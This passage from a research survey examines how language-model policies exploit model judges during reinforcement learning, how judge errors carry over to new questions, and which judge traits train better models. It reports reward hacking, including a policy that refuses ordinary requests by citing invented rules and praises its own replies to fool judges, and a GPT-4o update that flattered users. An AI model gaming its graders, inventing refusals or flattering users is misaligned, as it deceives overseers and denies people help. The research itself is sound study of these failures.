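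The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the ratio was higher, as we would expect if the feature spreads along with good answers. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the pattern agrees with the results for arithmetic. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the other two runs were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

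After exploitation began, the feature usually spread to at least another 40% of the answers within 100 steps. The particular format spread more slowly, probably because the policy often failed to produce it. When asked for it directly, the policy did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but hardly affected how fast it spread.

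Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On a medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a bonus, and 36.1% after training with a bonus for self-praise. With bonuses for the other two features it exploited on medical questions, it scored 43.2% and 44.4%. A 400-step trial run would not have revealed the most harmful bias on either task.

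### Judges that write out their reasoning

In mathematics with an answer key, fine-tuning a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning this model raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made the answers it accepted more likely to be right. But about 450 steps into training a policy, the reward from the fine-tuned judge suddenly rose, and scores from GPT-4o, which served as the reference, later fell steeply. Many of the policy's replies were now a single symbol or gibberish.

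The same thing didn't happen with the original, less accurate judge, although it also accepted many meaningless replies in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't capable enough to find that judge's weaknesses. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues support the idea that the original judge was safer but could still be exploited. On hard problems, their policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

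Both of these judges are *generative*, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas a *discriminative* judge outputs only the verdict. Huang and colleagues tested a discriminative judge with three billion parameters, and it accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of meaningless reply. When they used it in training, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They argue that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more ways to influence the verdict, and that training on yes-or-no verdicts teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features. The judges also differed in their training data, so the absence of written reasoning may not fully explain the result.

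Reasoning seemed to have the opposite effect on open-ended tasks in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. The trained judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, with four to eight billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

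Every non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and usually allowed a higher peak, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar trend among judges without special training. Within one model family, policies hacked the weaker judges faster.

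For policies trained with the reasoning judges, scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the policy based on Llama 3.1 got its high scores by refusing ordinary requests, justifying the refusal with an invented rule, and adding a favourable assessment of its own reply. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. The reference judge still gave such answers high scores after several changes to its instructions meant to expose the deception.

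The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, while Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The policies based on the two Qwen models didn't do as well. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared answers instead of scoring them, it again learned to deceive and scored 90.8%.

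Further experiments suggest why the reasoning judges and the reference judge could be fooled in the same way. Agreement with the reference judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
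| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 89.3 | kept rising |

Overall agreement can't explain the difference, since the 4B judge agreed with the reference less often than the 14B judges did. Only the judges in the last two rows imitated the reference judge's reasoning, and they probably copied its errors too, so they overrated the same answers it did. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning, of about 43 or 200 tokens instead of 980, led to lower final scores from the reference judge on average.

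Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective by the reference judge's standard. But a policy that refuses to write an essay has failed a developer who wants good answers, however high its score. The non-reasoning judges at least produced a visible gap between the two scores, whereas only reading the answers revealed the failure under the reasoning judges. Strong models may often share errors of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

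### When the judge checks a rubric

A policy trained on rubrics can earn undeserved reward one criterion at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit, and counted the credit as wrong if all three frontier models on a panel rejected it.

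With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, because a credit counted as wrong only if every panel member agreed that it was. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o mini to about the same degree on medical questions, so the result doesn't depend on the policy being small.

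The judges made three ordinary kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, they gave credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the answer implied a point without stating it, or didn't give the required support for it. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge. The policy seems to have learned to write more of the answers that judges tend to overrate, rather than discovering one new loophole.

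Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make such habits less profitable. At every step they left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria, using the same selection for all the answers in a group. GPT-4o mini was again the training judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy every 20 steps. For an eight-billion-parameter policy, the stronger judge's scores were as follows, with late training covering steps 400 to 600:

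| Test questions | Peak, full rubric | Late training, full rubric | Late training, half of the criteria left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Scientific | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. This only partly matches the arithmetic experiments, where honest answers beat a trick that worked half of the time because they still earned their full reward. Here, the criteria that reward honest work are left out as often as the ones the policy exploits, so the trick stays competitive. Stopping at the peak would have been better in both rows of the table, but finding the peak requires a judge that the policy hasn't learned to fool.

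A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of models to compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to answers from the same policy before training. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

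The likely cause is the way the rubrics allocated points. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A long answer can earn many of the points for inclusion and still contain false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test a more balanced rubric, so they have shown only a correlation. If this explanation is right, a better judge can't solve the problem alone, because it would still reward the wrong things.

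### Occasional checks by a trusted grader

When a reliable grader is too expensive to use on every answer, a developer can use it on some of them. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect checker at one step in ten, most of the plateaus they tested became delays. With the programming word, training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the perfect checker at every second step to prevent it.

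In most cases the policy kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so it had no further influence. The policy continued to learn from the steps that used the perfect checker, which explains why training was slow but ended well.

A developer can also choose which answers to check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) recommends auditing whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest answers passed the cheap test. When GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a single passing answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875. If seven of the eight pass, each has an advantage of 0.125. An exploit in the first group therefore influences the policy seven times as much, and catching it is correspondingly more useful. If all the passing answers in a group are exploits, changing their reward from 1 to −1 reverses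 every advantage, so the policy moves away from the exploit as strongly as it would have moved towards it.

On two sets of programming tasks, targeted audits reduced exploitation almost to zero. Random audits with the same penalty and budget did not, and they used more trusted verdicts. Two statistically unbiased corrections also reduced exploitation on one of the sets, but the policies trained with them scored 6 to 12 points lower in accuracy on new problems than those trained with targeted audits. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to extra randomness in the corrections' updates.

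Audits of either kind need a grader that doesn't share the judge's errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b was the obvious candidate, but it would have approved the deceptive refusals.

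## What does a trained model carry over from its judge to new questions?

Users mostly ask a trained model questions that were not in its training set, so a judge's errors affect them mainly through what the model learned that carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, looked for such effects in 814 training runs that taught models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The models memorised verdicts on single answers, which had almost no effect on how they answered other questions. But when a judge rejected most of the right answers to one kind of question, the model largely stopped answering questions of that kind.

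### Teaching a model when to abstain

The policies were a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions, and Yue and Vance then tested the policy on about 750 others. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

Yue and Vance trained some policies with an answer key and others with one of five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters as the judge. These judges saw the question and the policy's answer but not the reference answer. Yue and Vance also used two better-informed judges, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one of the small judges with the reference answer in its prompt.

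The small judges output a probability that an answer is correct, so a developer has to choose a threshold. If the policy's answer has a chance c of being right, and the judge's errors are random, answering earns more than abstaining when

c(1 − N) + (1 − c)F > 0.5, or c > (0.5 − F) / J

where F and N are the false positive and false negative rates. With a perfect grader, the break-even point is 50%. The table applies the formula to one judge, Qwen3.5 9B, and the Llama policy on PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works. The last two columns are Yue and Vance's results on new questions.

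| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answering pays above | "I don't know" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49% | 13% | 3% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 26% | 57% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.94 | 6% | 42% | 85% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 56% | never | 61% | 0.4% |

At the judge's usual threshold of 0.50, even a wild guess gets about as much reward as abstaining, so the policy answers nearly everything. A developer who wants it to abstain has to raise the threshold. At 0.80, the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does, and the break-even point is close to the ideal.

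At 0.98, the judge accepts only about 35% of the answers. Since 83% of Llama's answers were right, any judge this strict must reject more than half of the right ones, however accurate it is. A right answer then receives an average reward of 0.44, less than the reward for "I don't know". If the rejections were random, the policy would maximize its reward by never answering.

It still answered 39% of the new questions, because the rejections were far from random. Yue and Vance sorted PopQA's questions by type. The strict judges accepted 10% of the right answers in the fifth they accepted least, and 80% in the fifth they accepted most. A policy can therefore earn more reward by learning which types of question the judge tends to accept answers to.

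### Verdicts on single answers

Yue and Vance studied what happens to rewarded mistakes by building a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, always the same ones. After training, the grader accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned many of the mistakes the grader rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, as expected by chance. The result was similar with real judges. Each judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

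Anthropic found a memorised error of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in 2026. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, describes a geometry problem whose answer is 24. Training had favoured 48 because the label used for the reward was wrong. Anthropic does not say whether a model had produced that label. When Claude worked through the problem, it repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to an internal feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic saw no such conflicted reasoning in ordinary pilot use.

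Training with correct verdicts also did little to teach policies which of their own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest answers agreed, exactly as often as the trained policy abstained. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained model did under this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 higher, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

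Following each question from the untrained model to the trained one shows where the small differences come from:

| Grader | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 questions | Right answers turned wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sonnet | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Judge with the reference | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| The model's own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The last grader, described below, contains no outside knowledge, so its row shows how much answers change through training alone. The other three graders improved the net result by 0.4 to 1.2 answers per hundred questions compared with the last grader.

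This makes sense because the reward can only make some of the policy's existing answers more likely, and correcting the capital of one country gives the policy no information about who wrote some novel. The training was still useful, because the policy could now do in one attempt roughly what had previously required 32 samples and a vote.

The form of an answer did carry over, since a policy can use the same form for any question. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This can even help, as when training with one small judge, OLMo 2, led the Llama policy to answer in full sentences on one set of questions. About a third of the previously wrong answers became right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key.

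A preference for an answer position can carry over in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), several models learned to favour option A from a biased set of mathematics questions. They also chose A more often on MMLU, a general-knowledge test not used in training. When training switched to unbiased questions, some models soon lost the preference and others kept part of it.

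### Eleven rejected capitals

The 750 training questions from PopQA included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama policy answered 12 of these correctly before training. At its strictest threshold, 98%, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct.

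Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, the Llama model correctly named 187 of the former capitals and all of the present-day ones. After training with this judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly and 1% of the present-day ones. With three other strict judges, it gave that answer for 89% to 94% of the former capitals it had named correctly. Across the four judges, the Qwen model did so for 53% to 82% of the former capitals it had named correctly before training.

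Strictness explains part of this loss. An answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall abstention, cost the Llama policy about 50% of these capitals and the Qwen policy 19%. To find out what caused the rest, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the twelve known capitals. They did this with a strict judge's rejections and, for Llama, also with those of a judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key. The table shows how many of the former capitals each policy refused:

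| Verdicts changed to "rejected" | Llama, lenient grader | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 12 | 5% | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | – | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | – | 91% | 81% |
| All 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of two or three runs, some of which differed widely. The two Llama runs behind the 31%, for example, gave 9% and 54%. But every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any run of the same policy and grader with none rejected. With the lenient grader, one set of runs ranged from 0% to 13% and the other from 79% to 100%. This is strong evidence that twelve verdicts out of 750 can determine whether a policy answers a whole category.

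The contrast with neighbouring questions also matters. The Llama policy separated former capitals sharply from present-day ones only when the grader rejected one kind and accepted most of the other. When the copied rejections were spread arbitrarily over the training questions, the policy lost 95% of the former capitals but also 60% of the present-day ones.

The policy often distinguished between categories more sharply than the judge did. Among the capitals that Llama knew, the strict OLMo judge rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones, while the resulting policy refused 89% and 5%. The reward partly explains this. If a policy can't tell which answers within a category the judge will accept, it earns the most reward by answering every question in that category when the judge accepts more than half, and none when it accepts less. But this doesn't explain why, with the strict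 grader, the Llama policy refused most former capitals when only four of the twelve had been rejected. Yue and Vance also found that a rule based on expected reward alone did not account for the differences between judges.

The policies could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance stopped them from writing "I don't know", the Llama policies trained with strict judges gave the right capital for 95% of the former states on which they had refused to answer, and the Qwen policies for 90%. In most cases the answer was the same as before training.

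A policy can lose much more when the judge wrongly rejects some answers to every kind of question. On NQ-open, another question set, the answer key compared answers as strings with a few short references and rejected 37% to 39% of the right ones. In four of six runs, the Qwen policy ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. With refusals blocked, those four policies answered 4% of new questions correctly, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

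### Why overall accuracy hides the loss

Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former capital that the Llama policy knew. Refusing all of them raises the abstention rate by 1.5 points, which is easy to miss. In the test with the lenient grader, the policies that had lost the category abstained less overall, on 6% of questions versus 8%. Their true reward, based on the answer key, was 2.6 points lower, but a developer who trains with a judge because there is no answer key couldn't measure this drop.

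The strict judges moved refusals from some kinds of question to others, but they didn't make policies refuse more known answers in total. Across all three question sets, their policies refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections and the same abstention rate.

A more moderate threshold reduces the problem but doesn't reliably remove it. At the threshold that matched the answer key's acceptance rate, the Llama policy trained with the Qwen judge earned nearly as much true reward as at the usual threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. A sensible developer would choose this threshold by those measures, but the policy refused to name 42% of the former capitals it had known (10% to 68% in individual runs). With two of the other three judges, the loss at this threshold was 7% or less.

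In the training data, the strict judges had rejected many right answers not only about capitals but also to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Yue and Vance therefore tested the saved policies on 2,569 further PopQA questions. The Llama policies trained with these judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and almost unanimously. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

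### Five judges, or none

A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges doubted the same answers. At the strict threshold, the majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve known capitals, and the resulting policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. The majority separated right answers from wrong ones better than its individual members did, so a looser threshold might have prevented the loss. It would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

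Replacing the judges with the model's own answers worked better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals. Averaged over two models and three question sets, their true reward was within 0.2 points of that of policies trained with the real answer key.

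In earlier experiments, a policy trained on its own majority votes eventually collapsed, but those votes changed along with the policy. None of the 18 runs here collapsed, perhaps because the votes came from the untrained model and stayed fixed, or because the runs were short.

The method depends on the model's confidence being informative. The Qwen model was overconfident on TriviaQA, one of the three sets. Even when 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time, and the resulting policy scored 3.4 points lower than one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions. Requiring all 32 to agree can also make a policy refuse much of a category, as when the Llama policy refused 59% of the questions about former capitals.

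Training with better-informed judges also avoided the problem. Policies trained with Sonnet as the judge refused none of the questions about former capitals and earned 2.0 points more than policies trained on their own votes. Those trained with the judge that saw the reference answers did equally well on the former capitals when that judge used its usual threshold. When Yue and Vance made it accept only 35% of answers, it too passed its particular pattern of rejections on to the policies.

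### Beyond short factual questions

These experiments let a policy refuse for half the reward of a right answer. Without that option, a policy can't withhold answers in a category in the same way, and having right answers rejected might instead lead it to give wrong ones. The KL penalty also kept the policies close to the untrained models. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of their answers to new questions changed, and two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost half of their accuracy, so models may retain less knowledge under other training settings.

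Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful, which a model could refuse. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the task couldn't test the effect and they trained no models on it. It remains unknown whether a judge that dislikes, say, one style of legal argument would make a policy avoid a whole area of law.

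A judge can also pass on a preference through text that has no visible connection to that preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had models with one to two billion parameters write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for a certain animal, and it scored each list by the likelihood it assigned to that list. After GRPO training, Kim and Choi compared the policy with one whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the policy's preference clearly moved towards its judge's animal.

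The effects were tiny. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal named in the policy's answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Still, the result suggests that more than recognisable patterns can carry over, at least when the judge and policy are copies of the same model.

### Habits of deployed models

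Developers have traced some habits of widely used models to their rewards, although these accounts give little detail about the role of model judges. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

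The bias in that case came from people, who sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Users can't rate the answers a policy writes during training, so a model presumably learned to predict their ratings, but OpenAI doesn't describe this step. As with the lost capitals, the usual measurements didn't reveal the problem. Results on OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically.

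From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. This is probably a closer example of a model picking up an error from a model judge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for this personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without them. OpenAI doesn't say what computed the reward, but it was probably a model, because a simple script can hardly measure playfulness.

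OpenAI had applied this reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion even when those instructions were absent. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that a rewarded form of answer spreads to new questions, since a metaphor can appear in an answer on almost any subject.

Reusing the models' answers as training data reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It removed the reward and filtered such words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress these mentions.

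## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Among moderately good judges, accuracy on a set of labelled answers is a weak guide to which one will train a better model. Several of the judges that spoiled a policy in the experiments described so far were right most of the time. Developers still tend to look at accuracy first when choosing a judge, which is reasonable because very inaccurate judges do train bad models.

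### A minimum standard

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately checkers judge answers, then used checkers to train a model. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions from mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong answer, labelled by people. The checker is given a reference answer and decides whether another answer matches it. For the training, five checkers supplied the reward in GRPO for a Qwen2.5 policy with three billion parameters, using mathematics problems with 16 answers each.

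Since half of the benchmark's answers are right, J is twice the accuracy minus one. The last column gives accuracy on a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models disagreed.

| Checker | Accuracy | J | Accuracy, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% |
| Math-Verify (rules, not a language model) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
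| Llama 3.2, 3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% |

The policy improved markedly on three mathematics tests when trained with either of the top two judges. Yan and colleagues report that weaker judges could make it worse. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result more sharply, saying that judges with accuracy of 81% or lower left the policy below its starting point, while those with 92% or higher improved it. Four language models are too few to locate a threshold, and none had an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so the dividing line could be anywhere in that range. It could also differ for another policy.

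The harm at 81% is surprising. If the errors had been random, a J of 0.62 should only have slowed training. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a policy still improved at a J of 0.3. So either the small judge's errors followed patterns the policy could learn, or the judge did worse on this policy's answers than on the benchmark's. Yan and colleagues blame substantial bias in the rewards, which fits the first explanation, but they don't measure the judges' errors during training.

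The same tendency appeared with rejection sampling. A Qwen2.5 mathematics model wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, different checkers filtered them, and a Llama model with eight billion parameters was trained on the solutions that passed. Solutions accepted by gpt-oss-20b produced a better model on all three tests than solutions accepted by Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on the benchmark was 73%.

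Two other comparisons favour the better judge. In programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy reached a best reward of 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and levelled off at 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained medical policies with a weak and a strong rubric judge, also scored them on HealthBench. With the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the policy peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, the policy was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 31.6%. The weak judge's policy was only 2.3 points behind at its peak, and much of the strong judge's advantage was that training did not have to stop early.

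### Accuracy on which answers?

Accuracy alone can be misleading on the harder set. Of its 1,000 answers, 709 are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would be 70.9% accurate, but its J would be zero and a policy could learn nothing from it. The 4B Qwen judge is only slightly more accurate, at 72.4%. Developers face the same problem when their policy is usually wrong, because a judge can look accurate just by being strict.

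Removing the reference answers also lowers accuracy on the balanced set, from 92.0% to 74.4% for the 4B judge and from 81.1% to 62.1% for the 1.7B judge. A high score with reference answers therefore doesn't show that a model can judge answers without them.

Rankings of reward models also change from one benchmark to another. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. Yan and colleagues tried six reward models on their own pairs of answers. The model with the highest RewardBench score, 93%, picked the right answer in only 63% of these pairs, while another that scored 82% on RewardBench picked it in 78%.

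This may help explain why a much better checker sometimes makes little difference. xVerify is a family of small models trained to compare answers with an answer key. On *VerifyBench*, three of them score between 82.5% and 92.0%, while the rule-based Math-Verify scores 67.0%. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a source of reward.

Much of the gap in accuracy comes from answers that a mathematics policy rarely gives. Math-Verify is close to chance on multiple-choice and free-text answers, but it is right on 85.6% of numerical answers, compared with 93.8% for the largest of those xVerify models. The policy can also close some of the gap by changing how it formats answers. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put the final answer in the box where the checker looks for it. False negatives caused by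 a missing box lower the checker's measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but they may disappear after a few training steps.

Correcting a checker's false negatives can improve the trained model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked only the answers that a rule checker had rejected, policies gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and each step took 6% longer. In another study, a similar combination led to a gain of 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

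Sometimes a less accurate judge trains a better policy. In an experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a judge that worked through a checklist did worse on RewardBench than specialised reward models but produced better policies. Gupta and Joshi take this as a sign that breaking a reward into parts helps. Liu and colleagues provide a less encouraging example, in which a policy trained with a small reasoning judge learned to deceive both that judge and the reference judge.

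### True or false, or a mark out of ten?

Comparing different judges makes it hard to isolate the effect of accuracy, because the judges also differ in size, training and preferences. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues kept the same judge and changed only how it reported its verdicts.

They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3 1.7B, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The judge was either Qwen2.5 3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b. In the standard format, it considered one criterion per call, wrote a short critique and then answered true or false. The alternatives were a mark from 0 to 10 for each criterion, a verdict before the critique, a verdict with no critique, and a single call for the whole rubric. A separate grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored the finished policies on two medical and two scientific tests. The table gives the change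 from the standard format in percentage points, averaged over the four tests:

| Policy and judge | Marks out of ten | Verdict before critique | Whole rubric in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, weaker judge | +1.2 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stronger judge | +1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, weaker judge | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, stronger judge | +1.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

Marks out of ten beat true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because 16 coin tosses produce ten or more heads 23% of the time, and the comparisons aren't independent, since each policy was evaluated on two tests. In nine of the 16, the difference was less than one point, while the standard deviation between repeated runs was usually between 0.3 and 1.5 points. The result looks firmer for the stronger judge, where marks won seven of eight comparisons.

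Surprisingly, the more accurate type of verdict often trained the worse policy. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts on answers saved from training with the combined verdict of three stronger models. With the stronger judge, marks were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they trained the better policy nearly every time. With the weaker judge, marks were more accurate in three of four settings but trained the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

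Some of this contradiction may come from how accuracy is measured. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, but a mark of 7 gets 90% credit when the reference is 8, and a judge that always gave 5 could never score below 50%. The two accuracy figures are therefore on different scales, and a small difference between them means little. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the more accurate format was more useful.

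Zhang and colleagues think marks helped because they separated more answers. True-or-false verdicts gave both answers the same reward in 26% to 38% of the pairs within a group, and gave all eight answers the same reward in 3% to 8% of groups. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Marks reduced the number of tied pairs in every setting.

Their other results don't support this explanation very well. When the stronger judge gave verdicts without critiques on the Qwen3 policy's medical answers, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups were uniform, up from 35% and 6%. The policy lost six times as many groups but scored about the same, with 26.2% instead of 26.1% on one medical test and 32.3% instead of 32.1% on the other. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not represent all of training. But if ties were the main obstacle, an increase this large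 should have affected the scores.

### Verdict first or reasons first?

The weaker judge did better when it gave its verdict before its critique, in all eight comparisons and by 1.8 points on average. This is the opposite of what people usually expect, which is that a judge does better when it reasons before it decides. The order made practically no difference for the stronger judge.

One possible reason is that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then gives a verdict that matches it, because the verdict continues the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Verdicts given before the critique were also the most accurate in five of eight settings, and they agreed better with their own critiques. Judges that gave the verdict first also accepted more of both the good and the bad answers.

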